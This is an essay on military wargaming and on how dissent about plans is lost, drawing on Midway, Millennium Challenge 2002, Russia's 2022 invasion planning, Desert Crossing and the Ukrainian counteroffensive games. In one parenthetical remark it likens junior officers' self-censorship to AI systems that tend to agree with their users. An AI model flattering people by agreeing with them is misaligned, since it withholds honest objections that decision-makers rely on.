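Hanson warns commanders not to call a plan validated because their side won the wargame. He argues that a game succeeds when it leads the staff to correct the plan, which can happen when the commander's side loses and the staff learns why. A win that leads to no corrections is a failed game. Even a successful game doesn't validate the plan, so he wants staffs to treat results as plausible, not as predictions.

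A red cell can show that a plan may fail by finding one plausible way to defeat it, but to certify that the plan will work, the staff would have to cover everything the enemy might do, and it has no complete list. Hanson cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him. A red cell adds people to the search, but they have the same limitation.

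A defeat in a game can also come from errors in the game rather than flaws in the plan. An umpire may look up the wrong weapons table, or a faulty display may show a unit in the wrong place. Rubel calls such defects "game artifacts". Players cause some of them by taking more risks than they would with real lives. In Cold War games, they often lost groups of amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions, and those losses did not show that the plan was flawed.

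Rubel therefore borrows a method from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, which is to establish what happened, trace it back to its causes, and only then judge the means used. If the brigade lost its bridge because the enemy's tanks arrived an hour early, the staff can check the distance, the march speed and the engineers' building time outside the game. The evidence for the fault then no longer depends on the game. A loss caused by a die roll of 1 gives the staff little to check or learn from.

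Some findings need little interpretation. In a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster and could not assume it would arrive. A joint military game revealed that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Both are facts about the real world that people could confirm soon after the game. Rubel also trusts what a game reveals about command more, because the players in a headquarters really do pass messages and make decisions, even if the ships are imaginary.

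At the other extreme is the US Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. The scenario put Blue on the brink of a war in which it had to act fast or suffer catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. Blue struck first and won an overwhelming victory. The official assessment praised the speed of command that computer networks had made possible, although the organisers had supplied much of that speed themselves. Rubel, who observed the game, thinks the national leadership was so unrealistic that the victory did not support the assessment's conclusion.

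Games also change the people who play them. Perla and McGrady (2011), whose argument Hanson reports, hold that players suspend disbelief and construct the story through their own decisions, so its lessons stay with them. A commander who has lost a bridge on the map will probably watch the road junction. A vivid game can also entrench a false belief, as it may have done for the British officers of 1905 who came away convinced that they would have time to land in Belgium. Peter Perla writes that games may never give the right answers but can sometimes help people ask the right questions. He recommends a continuous cycle of games, exercises and analysis, with each used for what it does best.

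### A stronger claim: the Baltic games

Some analysts draw firmer conclusions from their games. Between summer 2014 and spring 2015, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran a series of wargames on a Russian invasion of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. *Rethinking Russia's Threat to NATO* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) says the games showed that Russian forces could reach Tallinn and Riga, the Estonian and Latvian capitals, in less than 60 hours. The original RAND report called the findings "unambiguous" and argued for a stronger NATO force in the region. After the analyst Michael Kofman criticised the report, *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) replied that the games taken together suggested a permanent NATO force of several armoured brigades would likely be enough.

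There are good reasons to read a game this way. RAND played a series, so the result didn't depend on one roll of the dice or one general's poor decisions. The forces were also very unequal. Under the square law, a side that is outnumbered three to one must be nine times as effective per unit to win, so an estimate of quality can be badly wrong without changing the winner. RAND used people and a map because existing models were ill-suited to the many unknowns of a Baltic campaign, its analysts explain in a passage quoted on the website of the Dupuy Institute, a group that studies combat data.

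RAND drew two claims from the games. The first was that NATO's existing defence might fail quickly, which is the sort of thing a wargame is good at finding. The second was stronger: that a particular addition would be sufficient, which comes close to certifying a plan. Cindy Regnier, a researcher who has studied the episode, criticises how the game was presented as though it had the credibility of science. Her criticism applies more strongly to the second claim.

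The arithmetic about unequal forces is also incomplete, because it covers only units that reach the fight with fuel and ammunition and whose commanders know how to use them.

### RAND compares its games with Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a group of RAND researchers met several times in the middle of that year to review their wargaming methods. All of them had helped design and run games involving Russia over the previous eight years, and they wanted to understand why the Russian army had done so much worse in Ukraine than in their games. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) presents the conclusions of these internal discussions.

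Part of the answer was that the wars were different. In the Baltic games, Russian ground forces greatly outnumbered the defenders and had an even larger advantage in heavy armour and artillery. The designers also assumed Moscow would prepare seriously for a war with NATO. In 2022, the Russian leadership expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse quickly and sent a force that was neither organised nor prepared for a hard fight. That force didn't follow Russia's own planning principles.

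The rest of the answer was that Russian troops were more poorly equipped and less well trained than the researchers had expected. They could not do on a large scale what Russian forces had done on a small scale in Syria and the Donbas, the part of eastern Ukraine where fighting began in 2014. Supply problems appeared very early in the war, which led Gentile and colleagues to question whether Russia could have sustained a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals.

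This is a weak test of the games because the reviewers were judging their own work, they call the result the proceedings of a discussion and not an in-depth study, and nobody has fought the war that the games depicted. NATO's Baltic defence may still have been inadequate. Gentile and colleagues warn against expecting Moscow to underrate its next opponent as it underrated Ukraine.

The 60-hour figure, though, now deserves less trust than it received in 2016. It depended on estimates of how well Russian columns could move, fight and refuel, and more games with the same estimates would only have produced the same figure. The review therefore advises wargamers to explain their assumptions clearly to players and readers, including why they made each one and how much depends on it.

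### Green's experiments with role-play

RAND's review dealt mostly with what armies can do. A wargame also produces decisions, such as whether the enemy counterattacks or gives up the town. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested whether role-play predicts decisions, using six real disputes that the participants were unlikely to recognise. Each role-player, usually a student, received one role and a short description of the dispute. The groups then played it out, typically for an hour or less, until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and matched their decision to one on a list. Other participants only read about the dispute and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also wrote to several hundred game theorists, who study the mathematics of strategic choice, and 21 sent back forecasts.

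The role-plays matched the real decision in 64% of 158 cases. The game theorists were right in 37% of 99 forecasts. People using their own judgement were right in 28% of 207 forecasts, about the same as chance.

Some commentators suggested that game theory might suit other disputes better, so Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three disputes of the kinds game theorists had tried to predict. He also dropped one of the original six, a drug company's board meeting, because the opposing party was absent. Dropping it was reasonable, but the meeting was the only case in which the game theorists had forecast more accurately than the role-players, by 84% to 76%. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight disputes.

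| Dispute | Chance | Own judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance sales through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
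| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance about four times in a thousand. Green had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to predict the results, and their median guess was that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the problem were no more accurate. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who worked systematically from similar past conflicts got 45% right, which was better than unaided experts but worse than role-play.

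Repeating the role-plays helped. When Green took the most common decision from all the role-plays of a dispute, it was right in seven cases out of eight. The game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. The role-plays got one case wrong, in which Dutch artists wanted financial support from the state and got it. Most of the role-plays of that dispute ended differently, and running more of them would probably have made the wrong forecast look more certain.

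Green acknowledges several limits. He studied only eight disputes, and he may have picked an unusual set by choosing ones with readily available information. Participants chose from a list of possible decisions, which in most cases he or a colleague had written after the dispute ended. There is no sign that the game theorists built formal models. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, remarks that forecasting studies seldom find such large gains in accuracy, but Armstrong is not an independent judge because he had supplied much of the earlier data.

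None of the disputes was a battle. The closest was the 1975 quarrel between Syria and Iraq over the Euphrates, when Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam and both countries had massed troops on the border. Nine of the ten role-plays ended as the real dispute did, with Syria releasing water rather than Iraq attacking. Green's results are a reason to take the opponents' choices in a wargame more seriously than a sceptic would, but they are not evidence about its casualty figures or march times.

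They are also a reason to play the enemy differently. In a U.S. Army COA wargame, an intelligence officer describes the enemy's moves from a prepared model, which is closer to one expert's judgement than to role-play. Several short role-plays of the enemy's headquarters would take little effort. Green estimates that writing up a dispute takes about a week and each play takes the equivalent of one hour of an expert's time. A staff would need several plays, because a single role-play was wrong 38% of the time. Neutral observers who knew the facts wrote Green's descriptions, but a staff has to write the enemy's role from its own intelligence, so every group that plays the role will share the mistakes in it.

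## How dissent is lost before and during a test

When a red cell finds a fault in a plan, the plan changes only if a player says in front of the commander what went wrong, the umpire lets the result stand, and the report describes the fault plainly enough that someone acts. An objection can be lost at any of these steps, often without anyone deciding to suppress it.

Wargamers use the term "wargame pathologies" for the recurring ways in which a game fails to inform. Rubel used the term in an unpublished paper in 2003, and Christopher Weuve and colleagues at CNA built a checklist around it the next year. As Hanson explains, the checklist divides a game into ten elements: objectives, scenario, database, models, rules, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and audience. Many of the faults it lists are ordinary mistakes, such as a scenario that ends before the consequences of the early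 moves appear, or a bored player filling a role he doesn't understand. Most dissent is lost in the five elements that Hanson thinks matter most to whether a game succeeds: objectives, scenario, participants, analysis and culture.

### Where an objection can disappear

Officers censor themselves before rank. A major who tells a general that his plan will fail is talking to someone who can affect his next posting, and nobody has to threaten him for him to know it. In March 2003 Lieutenant General William Wallace, whose corps was fighting in Iraq, remarked that this was not the enemy it had wargamed against. Hanson reports that the remark, taken out of context, nearly cost Wallace his command because it seemed to slight his superiors. Officers who watched that happen had a reason to keep similar remarks to themselves. (AI systems that tend to agree with their user pose a related problem.)

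The sponsor can determine much of the result by choosing the question. A game designed to show how the plan works differs from one designed to find out how it fails, and the Russian staff at Kiev in 1914 openly chose the first. Weuve and colleagues call this predetermination and note that it may be unintentional. Sponsors also leave some aims unstated for political reasons, and an observer from the sponsor's office can sway players just by showing which moves he likes. In a 2014 *Naval War College Review* article, Stephen Downes-Martin names the game director's superiors, the senior players in each team, and the sponsor as three sources of such pressure.

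A weak red cell can raise few objections to a plan. Hanson suggests that an operations officer with intelligence support may play an enemy commander better than the intelligence officers who usually do. The options the enemy is allowed matter as much as who plays it. Under Marine doctrine, staffs play the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, and also the one most advantageous to their own side. A staff that plays only the last will learn how to exploit success but will not test its plan against the other two. The Japanese naval staff took unusual care in choosing and isolating its enemy players for a game in September 1942. It chose intelligence officers whom the United States had interned in Washington and sent home, and it cut them off from all outside information until the game ended so that they could not absorb their colleagues' opinions.

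Umpires can remove a finding by changing a ruling. In Hanson's view, the change often does less harm than failing to record the original result and its cause.

Even an accurate game can end in a softened report. Suppose the brigade in the river-crossing example loses its bridge in all three games. Whoever writes the report can say "the enemy reserve destroyed the bridge in every game" or "the timing of the crossing merits further study". Both sentences are true, but only the first is likely to make a commander change the plan.

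Secrecy excludes dissent earlier than any of these, because it limits who can take part in the test. If only ten people know of a plan, only those ten can test it, and most of them probably wrote it. A logistics officer who knows that the road floods in spring can't object if he hasn't been told about the operation.

### Midway, 1942

After its victories in the first months of the Pacific war, the Japanese navy had to choose its next offensive. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff of the Combined Fleet under Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, wanted to attack the British in India. A four-day wargame of the plan in February 1942 went badly, and its players worried about finding the allied fleet and about their own ships' vulnerability to aircraft. The navy dropped the idea, so it could learn from an unfavourable game.

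Yamamoto preferred to seize Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific, to lure the American aircraft carriers into a battle where he could destroy them. The army objected until 18 April, when American bombers raided Japan and the threat to the emperor's safety ended most opposition. Under the plan, Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo's carriers would attack first, with Yamamoto's battleships 300 nautical miles behind them, too far away to help. The planners assumed that one round of air strikes would disable Midway's airfield. They also assumed that the American fleet would be at Pearl Harbor, would not sail until the attack began, and would then need three days to arrive.

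In the first days of May the staffs wargamed the plan aboard the battleship *Yamato*, with Ugaki as head umpire. Each staff worked separately and communicated by runner, which was a good way to imitate the difficulty of commanding scattered forces. But the players had had little time to study the plan, and many who doubted it said nothing. Nagumo, who played himself, had opposed the operation from the start. Yamamoto had rebuked him for a lack of aggression after Pearl Harbor, and Nagumo said privately that he "would rather go to Midway and die than be branded a coward".

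The officer playing the Americans brought his carriers out early and attacked Nagumo's from the flank, damaging them badly. An umpire declared this impossible, moved the American carriers away and had the turn replayed. The officer pleaded with him in tears, but the umpire would not reconsider, and Yamamoto's staff never prepared for such an attack.

In a second incident, Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, an umpire, ruled that bombers based on Midway had scored nine hits and sunk the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so *Kaga* still sank but *Akagi* escaped with slight damage at most. A carrier, presumably *Kaga*, then returned to play for the next operations, against New Caledonia and Fiji. Hanson names *Akagi* in one passage and *Kaga* in another, but only *Kaga* had sunk.

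Other objections got past the umpires, but Yamamoto rejected them. Nagumo's chief of staff warned that the carriers' radios might not pick up enemy transmissions, and officers suggested two ways of repositioning *Yamato* to relay them. Yamamoto turned down both. During the operation, *Yamato* received intelligence that American carriers might be on their way, but Yamamoto kept radio silence because he assumed that Nagumo had received it too. The historian Dallas Isom ranks this assumption among the greatest blunders of the battle. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, whose history of Midway, *Shattered Sword* (2007), relies on Japanese records, reply that the carriers could receive the signals perfectly well.

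Yamamoto did see the main danger. At the end of the game he asked what the carriers would do if the American fleet ambushed them while their aircraft were away attacking Midway. Nagumo's air officer answered with a slogan meaning roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto criticised the lack of a contingency plan and told Nagumo to keep half his level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes. But he gave the order orally, and Nagumo did not follow it in the battle.

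The emperor approved the plan on 5 May. Within three days, American aircraft had sunk one Japanese carrier and badly damaged another in the Coral Sea. A third lost too many aircraft to fight, which left Nagumo with four carriers for Midway instead of six. The Japanese commander from the Coral Sea reported to a second game on 25 May, but Hanson finds no sign that anybody re-examined the plan. On 4 June the American carriers attacked at essentially the time and place that the red player had chosen, and Japan lost all four carriers. In his diary Ugaki blamed conceit after past successes and the failure to study what to do if enemy aircraft appeared on the flank.

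Historians broadly accept that the game was a formality, but the sources are weaker than the story's fame suggests. The account of the bomb hits comes from a book by the naval airman Mitsuo Fuchida and Okumiya, the umpire whom Ugaki overruled. Parshall and Tully accuse Fuchida of misrepresenting events to suit himself. Hanson points out that these charges mostly concern the battle, and Parshall and Tully themselves cite the book for the umpire's ruling.

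The sharper dispute is over what the ruling shows. Parshall and Tully see hubris in the carrier's return. Hanson, like Rubel, thinks Ugaki was entitled to change the result, because high-altitude bombers seldom hit ships. On that view, the carrier's return is much weaker evidence of a rigged game than the removal of the American carriers, which ruled out the enemy move that mattered most. Hanson also considers a more innocent explanation, that the staff left the plan alone because it had passed the test, but he questions how much of a test it was.

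The same admiral had allowed a proper test eight months earlier. In September 1941 Captain Kanji Ogawa, a former naval attaché in Washington, played the Americans in a game of the Pearl Harbor attack. His patrols found the Japanese fleet, and he disrupted both waves of the attack and sank two carriers. The planners changed the route so that the carriers would approach from the north and make the last run at night. An October game showed that a shortage of tankers would cut the force to three carriers, so the planners found more tankers and raised it to six. Hanson attributes the contrast to culture, arguing that officers who were wary of the United States in 1941 had become used to winning by May 1942. Two sets of games are weak evidence for that explanation, but they do show that deference to admirals had not always prevented an honest game in the Japanese navy. Even in the better games,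 nobody prepared for the possibility that the American carriers would be away from Pearl Harbor, as they were when the attack came.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The former US Joint Forces Command spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge 2002, a wargame to test Rapid Decisive Operations, a new concept for winning wars quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the red cell, which represented a much weaker Middle Eastern state. He sank most of the American fleet on the first day in the game.

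The umpires refloated the ships and started again with tight limits on Van Riper's moves. In a later phase, they did not let him oppose an American amphibious landing, and they gave orders directly to his chief of staff. Van Riper eventually stepped down.

Van Riper had reason to feel deceived. He had also led the red cell in the previous year's game, Unified Vision. Its scenario let the American side find and destroy all 26 of his buried missile silos with technology that did not exist, and the final report left out how artificial this was. When he complained, the head of Joint Forces Command, General William Kernan, promised him that the next game, Millennium Challenge, would be "a free play and honest exercise". Van Riper later called it "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove".

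The organisers had a practical reason for refloating the ships, because the event also had training objectives that nobody could meet with the fleet sunk. They said that Van Riper had exceeded his mandate, and senior officials denied any undue influence on the result. Kernan later regretted the conflict over Van Riper's expectation of free play. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded the American side and had the most reason to be embarrassed, defended Van Riper's methods and the chance they gave people to learn. The first cause of failure that Gary Anderson and Dave Dillege gave in an article on the game's lessons was the attempt to combine a wargame, an experiment and a real exercise, which had conflicting purposes.

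The restart seems defensible, and the later restrictions much less so. A headquarters may refloat a fleet so that its crews can practise a landing, provided it keeps the first day's result as a finding. If it then stops the enemy from opposing the landing, the landing's success is no evidence for the concept. Hanson, who relies mostly on Micah Zenko's book *Red Team*, describes an unspoken aim for the American side to win and so "validate" the concept. Kernan's promise suggests that he, at least, meant to allow a real contest. Even an honest sponsor can end up with a scripted game if he combines a test and a training event in one exercise.

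### Russia's invasion plan, 2022

The Russian general staff has published no detailed account of how it planned the invasion of Ukraine, so no record of a test is available. Much of what outsiders know comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, particularly its report *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022). One of the report's writers is a former commander of Ukraine's airborne forces, so its writers probably had good access to Ukrainian evidence, but one side in the war also helped to write it.

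The RUSI report, in passages quoted by EA WorldView, says that a very small group of officials drew up the plan under Putin's direction, and that many officials who carried out parts of the preparation did not know its purpose. Even deputy heads of branches in the general staff learned only days beforehand that Russia meant to invade and occupy Ukraine. *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also finds that soldiers received little notice, which hurt their readiness and supply. The Insider's *RUSI*, a news summary of the RUSI report, says Russia planned to take ten days to invade Ukraine and to annex it by August. RUSI's *Operation Z* says Moscow allowed three days for Kyiv.

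CSIS also gives a calculation that could have been made without a wargame. Russia used between 150,000 and 190,000 troops against a country of about 44 million people, or roughly 4 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. Occupiers of hostile populations have sometimes needed as many as 20 per 1,000, which in Ukraine would have meant 880,000 troops. Four per 1,000 might be enough if hardly anyone resists. The size of the force therefore depended on the assumption that Ukrainians would not fight, which a single red player would have exposed if allowed to resist.

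We can only infer whether anybody raised this inside the Russian headquarters. According to a passage on the site crowroar.pages.dev, RUSI analysts found no fallback courses of action in the plan, no decision points at which the army might change its posture, and no evidence that anyone had asked what would follow if a key assumption was wrong. If the quotation is accurate, it describes the papers the analysts saw, and there may still have been a conversation nobody wrote down or a study that remains secret. Games of some kind did take place, since Euromaidan Press' *Russia had a secret plan to wipe Ukraine off the face of* (2022) mentions wargames for hunting down and killing Ukrainian activists, but those games would start from the assumption that the invasion had succeeded.

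In RUSI's *Did Russia's General Staff Miss Warnings of a Hard Campaign in Ukraine?*, Roger McDermott argues the opposite, that if outsiders could foresee a long campaign, the general staff must have considered one too. On 3 February 2022 Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel who had served in the general staff's operations directorate, wrote in a military weekly that senior staff officers read. He warned that Ukrainians would fight, that Russia could not count on control of the air, that the West would send weapons on a vast scale, and that cities favour the weaker side. Leonid Ivashov, a retired colonel-general, had already urged Putin in an open letter to abandon the war.

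That argument is reasonable but incomplete. The two men's warnings prove the information was available, and the general staff very likely had studies of a hard war in Ukraine in its files. But officers who did not know of this plan could not have compared it with those studies. McDermott's argument and RUSI's account of secrecy can both be true if the knowledge and the plan were in different offices.

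The reports that reached the top were also too favourable. RUSI's *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness* quotes Jack Watling, Oleksandr Danylyuk and Nick Reynolds on "a systemic problem of overreporting one's successes and concealing weaknesses to superiors" in the Russian special services. The services had told their superiors that a network of agents in Ukraine would actively support an invasion. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia’s Bungled Invasion* suggests more cautiously that planners may have been too certain of what such networks could do. A wargame that used the services' reports as its starting data would have produced an easy victory, even if the red cell played freely.

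Moscow had reason to keep its plan secret, because deception was part of it and surprise could have saved Russian lives. But the United States had been warning publicly of an invasion for weeks, so by February the secrecy probably hid more from Russia's own officers than from its opponents.

### The Houthi options, 2025

Officials sometimes argue over whether to make an assessment at all. On 5 October 2026 the *Washington Post* described Pentagon meetings in early 2025 on military options against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. According to the opening of the report in Political Wire's *Pentagon Dispute in Trump’s First War Foreshadowed Iran* (2026), General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested it would be wise to make fresh assessments of what military action might achieve before options went to President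 Trump. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, answered that "the time for assessments is over". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth agreed with Kurilla, according to the longer version of the report reproduced in Koya's *Pentagon officials' heated debates foreshadowed problems in Iran* (2026).

The *Post* relied on anonymous sources. Kurilla did not respond to its questions, and Brown declined to comment, but a person familiar with Brown's thinking did not dispute the account. Brown was the most senior officer in the American armed forces, so rank alone doesn't guarantee a hearing. As chairman, he could advise but not command, and once the secretary had sided with the regional commander, he could have pressed the point only by going to the president. The exchange is not evidence of why Trump later removed Brown.

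Weeks afterwards Trump began a 51-day bombing campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets. Two Pentagon officials, Dan Caldwell and Alex Velez-Green, had repeatedly asked what a long campaign would do to stocks of key munitions. The New Republic's *Trump Had a Practice Run for Iran. He Messed It Up Too* (2026) gives the episode too much weight by treating their worry as a prediction that came true in the war with Iran, which had its own disputed warnings. The stocks ran low in that separate and much longer war, and nobody knows what Brown's assessments would have found. Hegseth's spokesperson maintains that the campaign was a decisive success and helped to bring about a ceasefire. Kurilla also had some reason to be impatient, since the Houthis were already firing at ships and a headquarters can ask for new studies indefinitely. A deadline would have limited the delay, because a staff can play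 a short game in an afternoon, and a 51-day operation can usually start that much later.

### Red teams and what experiments say about them

The usual institutional remedy is a red team, which under American joint doctrine should be trained and independent. Zenko thinks its members need the right character, experience and interpersonal skills. Van Riper had plenty of character and experience, but what happened to him in Millennium Challenge suggests that a red team should also report to someone the plan's owner cannot overrule, or at least have the right to put its original result in the final report.

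Psychologists and management researchers have tested simpler remedies on small groups. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students work on a case by one of three methods. In devil's advocacy, part of the group proposed a solution and the rest attacked it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to build a rival proposal on opposite assumptions. In the third method, the group talked until it reached a consensus. Both kinds of structured conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing assumptions to light. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to go on working together.

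An appointed critic may be a poor substitute for a real one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups in which one member truly disagreed with groups in which one member had been told to argue the same position. The real dissenter stimulated more original thinking in the others, probably because people don't feel obliged to answer someone who is only playing a part. A staff might therefore do better to give the red cell to an officer who already doubts the plan than to assign the critic's role by rota.

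The evidence for the pre-mortem, which the red team in Baghdad used in 2010, is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the pre-mortem, later described this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But the researchers studied how people explained events and did not check whether the explanations were correct. A longer list of possible failures is still useful to a staff, which can check each item against the plan.

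Most people in such experiments are students, who risk only some awkwardness by criticising each other's answers, whereas a captain who criticises a colonel's plan may risk a promotion. The experiments can therefore show that one way of arguing produces better ideas than another once people are talking, but they provide little evidence about whether a junior officer will talk at all. They may also understate the benefit of structured conflict, because a staff that has spent a week on a plan is more attached to it than students are to a case they read that morning. The loss of goodwill probably also matters more in a headquarters, because its members have to go on working together, possibly under fire.

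### When to stop arguing

Armed forces have good reasons to end a debate once the commander has decided. Subordinate headquarters can't write orders for a plan that may change tomorrow, and a unit that expects a reversal may hold back while its neighbour advances. In September 2026 senior American officers disagreed over whether to strike the Houthis again, and some argued that a second front would be a "bad idea" while the war with Iran continued. Ynet's *‘Bad idea’ or ‘betrayal’*, drawing on American press accounts, reports that Trump ordered preparations for an attack and cancelled it three hours before it was due to begin, when munitions were already on the aircraft. The late objections may have prevented a mistake, but arguing earlier would have wasted less effort.

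The Pentagon lets a commander who disagrees with a proposed order to move or keep forces enter a "non-concur", which records his objection, but he still carries out the order. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Warnings Did Military Leaders Give Hegseth About the Iran War?*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report, says the heads of three regional commands and the navy's top admiral did this in August 2026 over longer deployments for the war with Iran. The Pentagon's spokesman called much of the *Post*'s reporting inaccurate, but in NOTUS's *Pentagon Pushes Back on Report of Military Concerns About Iran* he says that non-concurs are standard and that the secretary "sees them constantly". Recording objections is better than silence, but someone who sees them constantly may start to skim them.

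Commanders should still consider new facts after they close debate on a plan. When the emperor approved the Midway plan on 5 May 1942, Yamamoto was entitled to tell his officers to stop arguing and prepare. Three days later he had lost the use of two of the six carriers the plan called for. When a staff adopts a plan, it can list the few assumptions whose failure would reopen the decision and name the officer who must report such a failure. For Midway, one of those assumptions would have been that Nagumo had six carriers.

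## What happens to a game's findings when leaders decide

Even when a game is run honestly and its report describes the fault plainly, the report still has to reach the people who decide, and they may have reasons to go ahead anyway. If the operation later goes badly, the staff may never have tested the plan, or may have tested it with a wrong assumption built in. The finding may never have reached the people who decided, or they may have heard it and judged that something else mattered more. Critics usually say only that nobody tested the plan or that leaders ignored the test.

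A headquarters that never tests its plans needs different help from one that tests them but files the findings and forgets them. To tell which failure occurred, reviewers have to trace a particular finding and establish what the game showed, who heard about it, what they changed and what happened next.

### Desert Crossing, 1999

General Anthony Zinni, who headed US Central Command in the late 1990s, had a plan for defeating Saddam Hussein's army. After American aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, Kuwaiti and Jordanian officials told him that the strikes had badly shaken the regime and it might collapse on its own. By Zinni's account in *What Went Wrong in Iraq*, he realised that he could get to Baghdad but had no plan for the chaos afterwards. So he sponsored a game in Washington called Desert Crossing.

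A Hoover Institution record describes it as a seminar held on 28–30 June 1999. More than 70 people from the State and Defense Departments, the National Security Council, the CIA and other bodies heard a draft plan and discussed its phases and risks. Nearly everyone has since called the event a wargame, although this format was quite different from a contest against a red cell.

*Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) presents the declassified report. Participants expected "rival forces bidding for power", a country splitting along religious and ethnic lines, and interference from neighbours. Some groups thought a transitional government might face widespread bloodshed as factions tried to eliminate their enemies. According to *Cobra II* (Gordon and Trainor), the participants also concluded that Washington knew too little about possible Iraqi leaders and that planning for a post-Saddam Iraq "should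 begin immediately".

CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* says the participants in Desert Crossing assumed a force of 400,000 troops, so the game's best-known number was not one of its findings. Zinni traces the figure to earlier games under his predecessor, General Peay. The director of the archive that obtained the game's documents said they suggested Iraq would have become a failed state even with that many troops. But the documents show at most that 70 informed people expected serious trouble even with a force that large.

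The departments that would have had to act on the findings attended the game. Zinni asked the State Department and others to write a reconstruction plan, and he says they answered, "We don't do planning." Gordon and Trainor add that officials in the Clinton administration were busy with Arab-Israeli peace talks and North Korea. Zinni had his own staff outline the tasks, then retired in 2000. Before the 2003 invasion, he called his old headquarters and told them to revisit Desert Crossing, but they said they had never heard of it.

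In another account, which appears in Thomas Ricks's book *Fiasco*, Air Force General Victor Renuart says the command's planners considered the conclusions but rejected them because they called for three armoured divisions. The planners wanted one, plus a light infantry division. Zinni has also heard second-hand that officials dismissed the older war plan's assumptions as too pessimistic.

Both versions may be partly right. Strother reports that the first version of the invasion plan by Zinni's successor still called for 385,000 troops. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld heard that number and overruled it, insisting on far fewer. The work on governing Iraq seems to have had no such way of reaching top leaders, because no department had turned it into a plan that somebody would have to reject.

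### Ukraine, 2022

In the summer of 2022 Ukraine was preparing its first large counteroffensive. Lillis and Bertrand, in *US war-gamed with Ukraine ahead of counteroffensive and encouraged more limited mission*, reported for CNN that American officers had wargamed the operation with the Ukrainians to work out what forces Ukraine would need in different scenarios. Ukraine had first considered a broad operation that would recover territory around Zaporizhzhia as well as Kherson. The Americans urged a more limited one so that its forces would not get stuck on several fronts, and Ukraine narrowed the operation to the Kherson region.

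That September, the *New York Times* reported that Ukrainian officers had proposed two smaller attacks, one in Kherson and one near Kharkiv in the north-east, after a game suggested that a broad southern offensive would fail. American, British and Ukrainian officials then gamed the new plan and agreed that it could work. Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region within days and the city of Kherson in November.

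A finding changed the plan more clearly in this case than in the others here. It probably helped that the officers who would have to fight the battle took part in testing the plan, that they had weeks to change it, and that there was a less demanding way to get much of what the president wanted. It probably also helped that both sides had a reason to be frank, since the Americans learned from the exercises what equipment and ammunition would be useful. The Pentagon insisted that the final decisions were Ukraine's.

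It is harder to judge how good the finding was. Nobody launched the broad offensive, so nobody knows whether it would have failed. The success near Kharkiv doesn't prove that the second game modelled the battle well, either. As the Kherson attack began, an American spokesman said that Russia was already pulling units out of the east because it expected an offensive in the south. That withdrawal would have helped any attack elsewhere. But CNN's report has an advantage over most stories about wargames because it appeared before anyone knew the result. Its American sources would not predict that Ukraine would retake Kherson, so they were not claiming credit for a victory.

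### Ukraine, 2023

That winter the three countries' officers held eight large tabletop games to plan a second offensive, meant to drive south to the Sea of Azov and cut the land route from Russia to occupied Crimea. *US and the West insisted on Ukraine's targeted counteroffensive to cut off* (Mazurenko, 2023) summarises the *Washington Post*'s investigation of the planning, which drew on interviews with more than 30 officials. In the most optimistic scenario, Ukraine would reach the sea in 60 to 90 days and lose 30 to 40% of its soldiers and equipment. American intelligence put the chance of success at about even.

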